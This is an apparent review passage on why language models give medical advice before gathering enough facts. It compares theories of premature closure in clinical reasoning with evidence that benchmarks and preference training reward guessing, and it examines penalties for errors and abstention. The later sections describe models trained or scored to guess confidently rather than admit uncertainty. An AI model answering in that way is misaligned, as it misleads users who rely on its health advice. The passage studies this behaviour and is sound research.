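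Early errors often persisted. In 323 of 630 complete runs, the first diagnosis was wrong or only partly correct, and in 212 of those (66%) it was still not fully correct in the third round. The standard for a correct diagnosis rose from round to round, so these figures don't necessarily show a failure to reconsider. A model could name the right kind of leukaemia at first but later lose marks for leaving out its genetic subtype. Of the 307 diagnoses that were fully correct at first, 156 (51%) no longer were by the end, mostly because of the stricter standard. Over the same rounds, the share of completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17% to 12%. Braitsch and colleagues write that incorrect diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct ones, but their counts give 66% and 49%.

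The paper's abstract is also inconsistent with its results on reasoning quality. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the written reasoning of 17 models on a ten-point scale for clinical reasoning, and 91% of the scores were 6 or higher, the usual threshold for good quality. According to the abstract, reasoning quality "decorrelated from accuracy", but the correlation reported in the results is 0.56, which is moderate and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). Higher reasoning scores therefore tended to accompany more accurate answers, although models with fluent, well-organised reasoning were often wrong.

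The abstract lists search satisficing, anchoring and premature closure as the dominant failure modes. These labels came from the same reading of the models' reasoning, which found an error of any kind in only 89 of 1,008 evaluations (8.8%). The labelling scheme left out incomplete work-ups, missed findings and wrong diagnoses because the benchmark measured those in other ways, but an incomplete work-up is what premature closure should produce. The request logs are better evidence of how often models answer too early. A model that never thinks of a test writes nothing about skipping it, so its reasoning can look sound to a reader who judges it only on the information the model had.

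### When members of the public supply the facts

In OncoRounds, a model that asks for a test result gets it, whereas a chatbot depends on a person who may not know which facts matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this situation with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten doctor-written scenarios, chose what to do on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search.

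When given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 95% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56%. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions.

Missing facts were one cause. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message didn't contain enough information to identify the condition. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the models advised one to lie down in a dark room and correctly advised the other to seek emergency care.

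But premature closure doesn't explain the whole drop. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of the full conversations, roughly 26 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. The rest of the gap of about 60 points between the models alone and the participants arose between the model's reply and the participant's final answer. More questions from the models might have reduced this part of the gap too, since they suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average and only about a third were right. Still, much of it came from people not recognising or not using good advice.

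The three models date from 2024, and people acting out a scenario may describe symptoms differently from people who are ill. The trial's results with simulated patients matter more for newer research. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, but their performance on a given scenario was unrelated to that of the real participants.

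### Newer models

There is less evidence on models released since the middle of 2026, and it relies heavily on simulated patients. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. In its health section, a language model plays a patient with a fixed set of medical facts. The tested model should ask about certain points during the consultation, and its score measures how many it covers.

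On the health tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 59 out of 100, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 60 and Fable 5.1 scored 61. GPT-6 Sol and Luna scored 41 and 40. The highest health score, 62, went to MiniMax M3, which had the lowest average across the benchmark's five areas. GPT-6 Astra scored 97 on the coding tasks and 99 on the mathematics tasks. General ability evidently doesn't guarantee thorough questioning. The scores measure what a model had covered by the end of the conversation, not whether it gave advice first, so they don't give a rate of premature closure.

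A model can also collect many facts without learning what it needs. In *ELICITED* (2026), models including GPT-5.6 interviewed patients to decide how urgently each needed emergency care. The models differed most in the later rounds, once they had collected the obvious facts. Some collected more facts than others but left the urgency about equally uncertain, which suggests that the choice of facts matters as well as the number.

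OpenAI reports more encouraging results in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026). Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared those replies with replies from several models. The panel found that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, failed to seek needed context less often than both older models and the physicians who wrote replies. OpenAI published no rates, so the result is evidence of improvement but doesn't show how often the model still answers too early.

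### What a fair test needs

A fair test has to mix questions that contain enough information with questions that don't, because otherwise a model that always asked for more would get a perfect score. It also has to count delay as an error. Handler and colleagues included both kinds of question, and Feng and colleagues counted both answers that come too early and answers that come too late as errors.

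The proportion of underspecified to well-specified questions in a benchmark matters as much as including both kinds. Suppose model A answers 80% of underspecified questions too early and defers unnecessarily on 3.5% of the others, while model B answers 20% too early and defers unnecessarily on 30%. If half of all questions are underspecified, A makes timing errors on about 42% of them and B on 25%. If only a tenth are underspecified, A makes them on 11% and B on 29%. With both errors weighted equally, the ranking flips when about 31% of questions are underspecified. A benchmark that concentrates on hard, underspecified cases can therefore favour a model that would annoy most of its users by deferring too often.

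Choosing realistic proportions requires data on what people type. Bean and colleagues found that 16 of 30 first messages were incomplete, but a sample of that size is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 36% to 70%, and it covers only ten scenarios.

A fair test should also prevent models from scoring well by guessing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fairly small model got 60 to 70% of the answers right on an older medical benchmark from the incomplete opening alone. The researchers' own test repeats each opening with several different hidden answers. In a guessing game, for example, the model might learn only that an animal can swim, when the answer could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. A model that always guesses "dolphin" will be right in only one of the four versions. Huang and colleagues also record separately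 whether a model obtained enough facts to settle the answer, and they found that models often stopped before that point. A medical version could use the same opening message about burning chest pain for two cases, one with a harmless cause and one with a cardiac cause.

Clinicians should judge the replies, or at least check a large sample of the model judges' labels. One clinician isn't enough, since Afrasyab's two independent clinicians disagreed on 13 of 50 replies. Medical educators use script concordance testing to score questions on which experts disagree. The test-taker reads a short case, a possible diagnosis and a new fact, then rates how the fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, usually from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experts answers first, and the test-taker's credit depends on how many of them gave the same answer.

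For instance, a doctor suspects acid reflux in a patient with burning chest pain, then learns that the pain comes on when the patient climbs stairs. If six of ten experts answer −1, three answer −2 and one answers 0, then −1 earns a full point, −2 earns half a point and 0 earns a sixth. In *ER-Reason* (2025), emergency physicians used real hospital notes to write sequences of such items, each adding the next piece of evidence about the same patient.

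Script concordance testing supplies every new fact, so it can detect a model that fails to revise its first diagnosis when the evidence changes, but not one that never asks for the evidence. To test for premature closure, an examiner could withhold the fact that climbing stairs brings on the patient's pain and record whether the model asks what triggers it before recommending an antacid.

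## The dispute in medicine over hasty reasoning and missing knowledge

Medical researchers explain premature closure in three main ways. Some think that clinicians usually know enough to reach the right diagnosis but don't check their first impression. Others think that clinicians lack the particular knowledge that would have shown them their first impression was wrong. Still others focus less on the individual clinician's thinking than on whether the clinic or hospital would catch the mistake. These explanations overlap, and some researchers have published papers defending more than one, but they lead to different remedies.

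### Unchecked intuition

The first explanation comes from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive and largely unconscious thinking (Type 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (Type 2). Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 1*, apply the theory to diagnosis. They cite a rule of thumb that people spend about 95% of their time in the intuitive mode, relying on mental shortcuts that usually work. When a shortcut fails, the clinician seldom notices, because the process was largely unconscious. To correct the mistake, the clinician must break away from the intuitive answer, which Croskerry and colleagues call "decoupling", and test it deliberately.

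In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man came to a walk-in clinic near closing time on a busy day. He hadn't had a bowel movement for four days and wanted a laxative. He also had lower back pain and tingling in his legs. The doctor examined him briefly and prescribed a stronger laxative. That night he couldn't urinate and went to an emergency department, where he recalled straining his back while lifting something about four days earlier. A scan confirmed cauda equina syndrome, a compression of the nerves at the base of the spine that can permanently destroy bladder control. Surgeons operated immediately and he recovered.

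The back pain and tingling didn't fit simple constipation. Croskerry and colleagues list premature closure among the clinic doctor's likely errors, with fatigue as a possible contributor, but they admit that nobody can tell from the description which kind of thinking the doctor used. A doctor who had never learned to connect constipation with the spinal nerves could have prescribed the same laxative even after an hour of thought.

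Reviews of past errors are the main evidence that doctors have the necessary knowledge. Graber and colleagues analyzed 100 cases in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) and found that "faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon". Croskerry and colleagues read such reviews as evidence that "flaws in clinical reasoning rather than lack of knowledge" cause most cognitive errors.

*Teaching Critical Thinking* (Royce, Hayes and Schwartzstein, 2019) makes the same argument from malpractice claims. Of more than 23,000 claims in Massachusetts, 20% involved a diagnostic error. Analysts found a lapse in clinical reasoning in 73% of those, but attributed only 3% of all claims to a lack of knowledge. The gap is smaller than it looks because the two percentages have different bases. If all the knowledge cases were diagnostic errors, they would make up 15% of the diagnostic claims. Royce and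 colleagues also cite a finding from *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting* (Gandhi, Kachalia and colleagues, 2006) that failures of judgement contributed to 79% of errors, but they omit the same study's finding that gaps in knowledge contributed to 48%.

This explanation suggests a remedy called cognitive forcing, which uses rules to make clinicians reconsider even when they feel no doubt. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (2013), by the same three authors as the first paper, lists several such rules. A clinician might have to rule out the worst case before settling on a milder one, or look for evidence against the first impression. A stopping rule sets how much information is enough for a decision. Some safeguards outside diagnosis are much stronger. For example, removing concentrated potassium from hospital wards makes one dangerous mistake impossible, whereas a cognitive forcing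 rule works only if the clinician remembers to apply it.

Stopping rules are the most direct answer to premature closure, but Croskerry and colleagues list no published example of one or of the worst-case rule. Reviewers disagree about cognitive forcing as a whole. *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly, 2016) reviewed it favourably, while critics of cognitive forcing say that it has not reduced errors in trials. Many trainees still learn as fact that medical errors come mainly from faulty reasoning. *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (Ginsburg, 2025), a lecture for new emergency medicine residents, opens by attributing medical errors largely to "errors of cognition rather than lack of knowledge".

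### Missing knowledge

Geoff Norman, Sandra Monteiro, Henk Schmidt and Sílvia Mamede are the main critics of that view. They hold that fast and slow thinking can both go wrong, and that clinicians avoid errors by knowing which findings distinguish diseases that look alike. In *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* (2024), Pelaccia, Sherbino, Norman and colleagues call the two kinds of thinking "engines" and knowledge the "fuel". By knowledge they mean experience with patients as well as textbook facts. An experienced doctor's first guess tends to be good because the doctor remembers thousands of patients, and those memories also supply the alternatives when the doctor reconsiders.

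These critics distrust reviews of past errors because reviewers usually know how the case ended. Pelaccia and colleagues describe an experiment in which members of the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine looked for cognitive biases in written cases. The members agreed no more than chance would predict, and they found twice as many biases when the last sentence revealed that the diagnosis was wrong. Braun and colleagues found far more gaps in knowledge among students than Graber had among doctors. They suggest that Graber's team may have had too little information to detect such gaps and so recorded some of them as premature closure.

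One of Graber's cases shows how hard it is to separate hasty reasoning from missing knowledge. A doctor took a patient's persistently high white-cell count as a sign of sepsis, when the cause was myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder. The reviewers classified this as faulty reasoning because the doctor had given the count too much weight. But a doctor who didn't know that the syndrome can look like this would have no reason to think of it, and Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* that even a doctor who knows of the syndrome may not know this.

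Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as knowledge. If a doctor can describe a disease when asked but doesn't think of it at the bedside, Croskerry's side calls that a failure of reasoning, while Norman's side can say the doctor stored the knowledge too poorly to retrieve it. The second explanation is hard to refute if it covers every failure to remember. To test it, researchers have to measure or change what doctors know before the doctors see the case.

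### What reading speed shows about closure

Al Essa, Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues timed students' reading to test two explanations of how a misleading detail causes diagnostic errors. Students should spend less time on the rest of the case if the detail makes them settle on a diagnosis, and more if it makes them consider two competing diagnoses.

In one of the 12 cases, a 45-year-old lawyer has persistent pain in his upper abdomen. He drinks heavily, his liver feels irregular and his ankles are swollen, all of which fit cirrhosis. The misleading detail is an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier. Each student diagnosed four cases with a misleading detail at the start, four with one at the end and four with none, and never saw the same case twice. The history, examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, so the researchers could time how long students spent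 on each.

| Misleading detail | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Rate of misleading diagnosis | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| At the start | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The early detail sped up reading most in the physical examination, where time per word fell by about 16%. This is consistent with students making up their minds during the history and skimming what follows.

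Al Essa and colleagues call premature closure a consequence of bias because they think misplaced confidence comes first. The detail suggests a disease, the student trusts the suggestion too much, and then stops reading carefully. If they're right, telling students not to stop early addresses only the last step of the error. The researchers think students trust the detail because they don't know the disease well enough to see how little the detail proves. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure the students' confidence or test their knowledge of the diseases.

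Less reading time doesn't prove premature closure either, because confirmation bias could also explain it, as the researchers concede. A bigger problem for their account is that students gave the misleading diagnosis almost as often when the misleading detail came last, after they had read nearly the whole case at close to normal speed. Such a detail can evidently cause this mistake without cutting anyone's reading short. The researchers also don't report whether the students who sped up most were the ones who got the diagnosis wrong.

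Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, objects that the shift towards the misleading diagnosis may not be a bias. A history of prostate cancer makes a recurrence more likely, so a rational reader would also take it into account. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the man's other history favours cirrhosis over recurrent cancer by 2 to 1, the old operation favours cancer by 4 to 1, and the liver findings favour cirrhosis by 5 to 1. The combined odds are 2 × 1/4 × 5, or 2.5 to 1 for cirrhosis, whatever order the facts come in. Without the operation they would be 10 to 1. Premature closure would be stopping before the liver findings, when the odds are 2 to 1 for cancer.

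Norman used AI to model this kind of calculation on the cirrhosis case and reported the same shift whether the detail came early or late. His explanation could account for most of the lost accuracy, since the gap between 0.11 and 0.17 wasn't statistically significant. It doesn't explain why the students read faster after an early detail.

The examinations a clinician omits are more direct evidence of premature closure than reading speed. Al Essa's students received every finding without having to ask for it, but *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* (2026) describes simulations in which students chose the order of their own assessment, so observers could see when someone ended it too soon.

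### Teaching doctors to tell similar diseases apart

Experience doesn't always make doctors less prone to premature closure, though it should if knowledge protects against it. In *Avoiding premature closure and reaching diagnostic accuracy*, Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues (2017) gave 75 people cases in which contradictory information arrived midway. According to Royce and colleagues, senior doctors were no more accurate than residents or students and tended to stick with their first impression.

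Mamede replies that years of practice are a poor measure of the knowledge that matters. In her Dutch study with Goeijenbier, 62 residents first judged whether suggested diagnoses fitted a set of cases. They then diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled a disease they had just seen but had a different diagnosis. This was meant to produce availability bias, the tendency to judge a disease likely because an example comes easily to mind. Finally, the residents had up to two seconds per finding to say whether it belonged to a given disease.

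Residents in the top half for knowledge of the findings that distinguish similar diseases wrongly diagnosed a disease they had just seen in an average of 0.35 cases out of the four vulnerable ones, compared with 0.97 for the bottom half. The two halves had similar clinical experience and took about the same time. Both spent slightly longer on the vulnerable cases than on the others (79 seconds against 76), whereas Al Essa's students had sped up after an early misleading detail, so a misleading influence doesn't always shorten thinking. But the researchers didn't control who knew more, and the residents with more knowledge may also have reasoned better.

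Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, addressed that problem by teaching the knowledge. They recruited 91 second-year residents from eight Brazilian teaching hospitals and randomly assigned them to study diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. For each practice case, the residents named a diagnosis and then filled in a table of alternatives, listing the findings for and against each disease and the expected findings that were absent. They then identified the findings that distinguished the diseases and compared their tables with ones that four experts had completed. The exercise took two hours.

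A week later, the residents took part in what they believed were two unrelated studies. In the first, they read several cases, including one of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis. In the second, they diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled inflammatory bowel disease and three resembled viral hepatitis, but none of the patients had either disease. On the cases that resembled the disease they had just read about, residents who had studied that group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1 and those who had studied the other group scored 0.24, a difference of 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27). On the remaining cases, the two sets of residents did not differ significantly.

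This is the best evidence for the knowledge explanation, mainly because every resident, including those in the comparison group, spent two hours questioning first impressions and writing out alternatives. That is close to what advocates of cognitive forcing recommend, yet the training protected residents only on the diseases they had studied. If the habit of questioning had produced the benefit, it should have carried over from diarrhoea to jaundice.

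However, the trial doesn't show that knowledge prevents premature closure. It tested availability bias, over a single week, with written cases that contained every fact needed for the diagnosis, so nobody had to decide whether to ask another question. Mamede and colleagues expect bias to do more harm where doctors must gather the facts themselves, because a wrong first idea also misdirects their search. If so, knowing the distinguishing findings might help even more there, because doctors would know what to look for, but the trial didn't test this.

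Both sides accept that debiasing depends at least partly on medical knowledge. Mamede co-wrote both of Croskerry's papers on debiasing, and the first says that a doctor can override an intuitive answer only by knowing the alternatives. Royce and colleagues also think that training in biases is unlikely to help people who lack medical knowledge. The two sides still disagree about whether a general habit of reconsidering adds much for people who have that knowledge.

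### Errors that no one catches

Gordon Schiff, the lead author of the DEER taxonomy, calls diagnosis a largely "open-loop" system because doctors have no systematic way to find out how their diagnoses turned out, according to HealthDay's *Physicians Lack Feedback on Accuracy of Diagnoses*. As a result, they often never learn that they were wrong. In an interview with AHRQ PSNet, Schiff gave the example of a patient he might send home with back pain who later turns up at another hospital with an abscess beside the spinal cord. He might hear of it only through a lawsuit. He therefore wants routine follow-up and feedback. He and his colleagues also want doctors to rely less on memory and to have "breathing space" to reflect and discuss.

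Good evidence indicates that such failures are common. Graber and colleagues found system-related factors, such as inefficient processes and poor communication, in 65% of their cases and cognitive factors in 74%, so at least 39% involved both. In the malpractice claims Gandhi and colleagues studied, 45% of the errors involved the lack of a proper follow-up plan and 20% involved a handoff between clinicians. These figures show where care broke down but don't measure how many errors better follow-up would have prevented.

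Feedback also matters to the other two explanations, because doctors need it to learn that a shortcut is unreliable or that two diseases are easy to confuse. But it mostly helps later patients, and can help the current one only if someone checks on them before the harm is done.

In *Cognitive debiasing 2*, Croskerry and colleagues recommend seeking other opinions as another safeguard in complex cases, but the support is weak because the study they cite used an experimental bargaining game. One of their cases shows how a second opinion can fail. A psychiatric hospital sent a 19-year-old woman with bouts of rapid breathing to an emergency department to rule out pneumonia. She took birth control pills, which raise the risk of blood clots, and her heart was beating fast. The resident put her symptoms down to anxiety and asked a senior doctor to check the chest X-ray. The senior doctor correctly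 said that it showed no pneumonia and agreed that she could go back. While waiting for the transfer, she had a cardiac arrest and died. The autopsy found massive clots in her lungs, which the resident had not asked the senior doctor to consider.

### What each explanation predicts for a language model

Suppose a chatbot recommends an antacid for burning chest pain without asking whether exertion brings the pain on. If the explanation of medical error as unchecked intuition also applies to models, the chatbot could have explained why exertion matters but answered before using that knowledge. An external check should then help. For instance, a developer could add a harness (software around the model that controls when its answer is released) that holds back the recommendation until the model has looked for a dangerous alternative. The same rule should work for many medical complaints, and it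 should help most where the model can already identify the alternatives.

If missing knowledge is the cause, a general rule of this kind will do little, because the model would reconsider with the same weak link between exertion and the heart. Training it on contrasting cases of reflux and angina should work better, but the improvement should stay mostly within chest pain, as the Brazilian residents' did within the diseases they had studied. Pelaccia and colleagues compare human memory to generative AI because both retrieve knowledge by similarity of associations, but they make the comparison only in passing, and it is not evidence that the same teaching would work on a model.

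If the system explanation also applies to chatbots, a chatbot that asks better questions and knows more will still miss some cardiac cases, and its operator will need to catch them. The operator could message the user the next morning or have a second model review the conversation. The second model should see the user's own words, because a summary that says "reflux" could mislead it as the resident's question misled the senior doctor. The operator would also have to find out which users had heart disease and use those cases in training, since the model's weights don't change when a user ends up in hospital.

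## The view that training and scoring reward answering

A language model may also answer early because its developers rewarded answering, a reason with no close counterpart in medicine. On this view, a chatbot that recommends an antacid without asking about exertion may have the knowledge and reasoning ability to identify exertion as relevant, but its training rewarded definite answers more than questions.

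### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this idea to explain why models state plausible falsehoods with confidence. Most tests give a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can't lower the score and sometimes raises it. Guessing a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while saying "I don't know" has none. Students face the same incentive in exams, but they also learn outside school that bluffing can have bad consequences.

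Test scores can have this effect even if they are never used directly in training. Developers use them to choose between training methods and between finished models, so a version that guesses more has an advantage. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it made almost three times as many errors.

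Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The tester chooses a confidence target, t, and sets the penalty at t/(1 − t). Abstaining scores 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 60% confident would gain 0.6 points and lose 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points on average, for an expected score of −0.6, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so it should answer. This is equivalent to the treatment threshold in medicine, which is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, when the harm is 3 and the benefit is 1.

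Even a small penalty for errors can change which model scores higher. With one point deducted for each error, o4-mini would average −0.51 on the same SimpleQA answers, and gpt-5-thinking-mini would average −0.04.

The argument only partly fits premature closure because it concerns facts the model doesn't know, rather than facts the user left out. Kalai and colleagues' analysis excludes errors that depend on this hidden context, though they note that right-or-wrong scoring also gives no credit for asking for clarification.

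Adding a penalty wouldn't necessarily fix that. In the chest-pain example, the cause is reflux in 95% of cases. A model that answers "reflux" would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 points at t = 0.75, and still 0.5 points at t = 0.9. Asking about exertion would score 0 unless the test let the conversation continue. To discourage the early answer, a test would have to penalise a missed heart attack much more than an ordinary mistake, or give credit for what the question achieves.

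### Raters who see only one reply

Preference training, in which raters compare replies to the same message, could also favour direct answers. A direct answer looks complete, whereas a clarifying question is useful only once the user has replied. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that raters who see a single turn therefore prefer answers that presume one interpretation.

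Researchers have tried judging replies by how the conversation later turned out. Suppose five people ask the same question about "football", and three mean soccer while two mean the American game. A direct answer about soccer satisfies three of them. Asking which sport they mean satisfies nobody at first, but it could satisfy all five once they reply and the model answers, so the question would be rated higher. In a tie, the direct answer is rated higher, which discourages needless questions.

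The raters in the experiment were simulated. Zhang and colleagues took search queries that several human annotators had answered and treated each distinct answer as what one user wanted. A language model then played those users and replied to the clarifying questions. The researchers trained three fairly small models and tested them on 1,960 questions. The table shows their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a model gives wrong answers or misses answers that users wanted.

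| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, plus single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, plus preferences based on later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, preferences based on later turns | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Among the models that always asked, preferences based on later turns gave scores 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than single-turn preferences. This suggests that single-turn ratings are poor at identifying useful questions. It doesn't test whether raters prefer direct answers, because the single-turn preferences came from an existing scoring model that ranked clarifying questions only against one another.

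Some of the benefit may also have come from hints. Even on questions with only one accepted answer, Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 when it answered directly to 38.3 when it asked first. The simulated users knew the answer they wanted. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, but other replies could still have hinted at it.

The models that could choose whether to ask are closer to what a chatbot needs, but they improved less. Llama 2 asked about 56% of the time, but its choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time. Asking at random at the same rate would have matched them 52.1% of the time. The model was somewhat better at recognising when its own direct answer would be right (61.9% against 55.4%).

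Preference training may also make models overconfident. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared public versions of four open models from before and after that stage of training. The study measured overconfidence on multiple-choice questions as the average probability a model gave its chosen option minus its accuracy. Overconfidence rose in all four models, by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. Yet all four scored better after preference training when tested on short factual questions with a stated penalty for errors.

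### Questions that come with all the facts

Models may also learn to answer early because the questions they train on are usually complete. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, note that medical question answering usually presents the relevant findings in a full vignette. Handler and colleagues similarly note that multiple-choice tests treat one option as correct and reward choosing it. A model trained mainly on such material gets few examples where the right next step is to ask for a missing fact.

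This view is plausible but has little direct evidence. The best test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on complete cases and one on a mixture of complete and incomplete cases. Zhang and colleagues did something loosely similar by training models on examples of both asking and answering. After this training but before any preference training, Llama 2 asked on 12% of questions, Llama 3 on 40% and Gemma on 43%. Models can therefore learn to ask from examples, but the same kind of training had very different effects on different models.

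Better training text wouldn't remove every unsupported answer. A model can learn spelling from recurring patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before later training corrects it. They derive this for error-free text, which may include many admissions of ignorance.

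### What happens when the reward changes

If rewards cause early answers, models trained under different rewards should differ in how readily they answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested this by training copies of a small model on logic puzzles. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0 and 20 points, depending on the copy. The training was otherwise nearly identical.

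With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of puzzles wrong. With penalties from 1 to 5, its error rate fell below 2%. It abstained on about 5 to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95% of the hard ones, so it had not become uniformly more reluctant to answer. With a penalty of 20, though, it abstained on every puzzle.

Mohamadi and colleagues found a similar but less sharp trade-off with a larger model on difficult mathematics problems. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% but raised abstention from almost nothing to 34%. With a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell to 6.25% and the model still got 87.6% of the problems right. The trade-off also appeared on medical exam questions, including a set the model hadn't trained on.

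These experiments are good evidence that rewards can make a model guess or abstain. They don't show that rewards are why current chatbots fail to ask about missing facts, because the problems had no missing facts and the model could only answer or abstain. Murphy and Saenz provide more direct evidence from simulated patients, where rewarding only the final decision sometimes taught a model to commit too early.

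### Telling a model what a mistake costs

Telling a finished model the penalty takes much less compute than retraining it, but has had mixed results. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that penalties from 0.1 to 100 hardly changed how often models answered.

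In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found a stronger response in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which all abstained more on SimpleQA as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, each model scored below zero, so it would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that instructions can't override a habit that training has rewarded. Alternatively, models may not know how likely they are to be right. Wang and colleagues tested this by applying the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence themselves. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09, so the model's stated confidence contained useful information that its decisions didn't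 reflect. But all ten models still scored below zero, because their stated confidence was often far too high. Both explanations seem partly right.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that confidence drives abstention on four-option questions, even after accounting for how hard the questions are. Models seem to have more trouble adjusting to the stakes. Moon found that wording affected abstention in small open models far more than the stated threshold did. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. An evaluator who saw only the 91% figure might wrongly conclude that the models were being careful.

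Training a model to follow stated thresholds didn't reliably help either. Moon trained one open model on questions with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at other thresholds. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but more than 90% when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words. The model had learned something closer to a response to particular phrases than to the rule itself, though larger models may learn the rule better.

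Stating the harm of errors worked better in the triage study by Yamin and colleagues, where GPT-5-mini caught many more emergencies after they told it how bad missing one would be. This may be because the model had to choose between two pieces of advice and could be cautious without withholding an answer. If so, it may be easier to get a model to escalate when the stakes are high than to say it doesn't know.

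### Urgent and harmless-looking questions

Models hold back much more on urgent questions than on harmless-looking ones, which a general reward for answering doesn't explain. Handler and colleagues suggest that training represents signs of urgency more strongly than signs of missing context. Preference training could have this effect. Raters can see that a reply about crushing chest pain should mention emergency care, but they can't tell from a question about ibuprofen that the user takes warfarin.

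That would explain the contrast, but checking it would require the developers' preference data. The contrast is also weak evidence for the reward view because other explanations predict it. A model that knew the standard danger signs but had little idea which details mattered in ordinary complaints would behave similarly. Handler and colleagues' labels also explain some of the contrast.

### Whether benchmarks have changed

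Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that were either influential or used by influential leaderboards. Nine scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, gave it partial credit at most. Specialised tests of hallucination already exist, but Kalai and colleagues argue that these can't outweigh the many popular tests that reward guessing, and they would rather change the popular tests.

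In their 2026 experiment, each model answered a question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer trying to rank higher on a leaderboard would leave it out. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the same safeguard raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

Some benchmarks, including HealthBench and MedEVM, already penalise mistakes. Kalai and colleagues also mention a recent "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. But in April 2026 they still described accuracy as a dominant measure, and their survey of ten benchmarks doesn't show how many have since adopted stated penalties.

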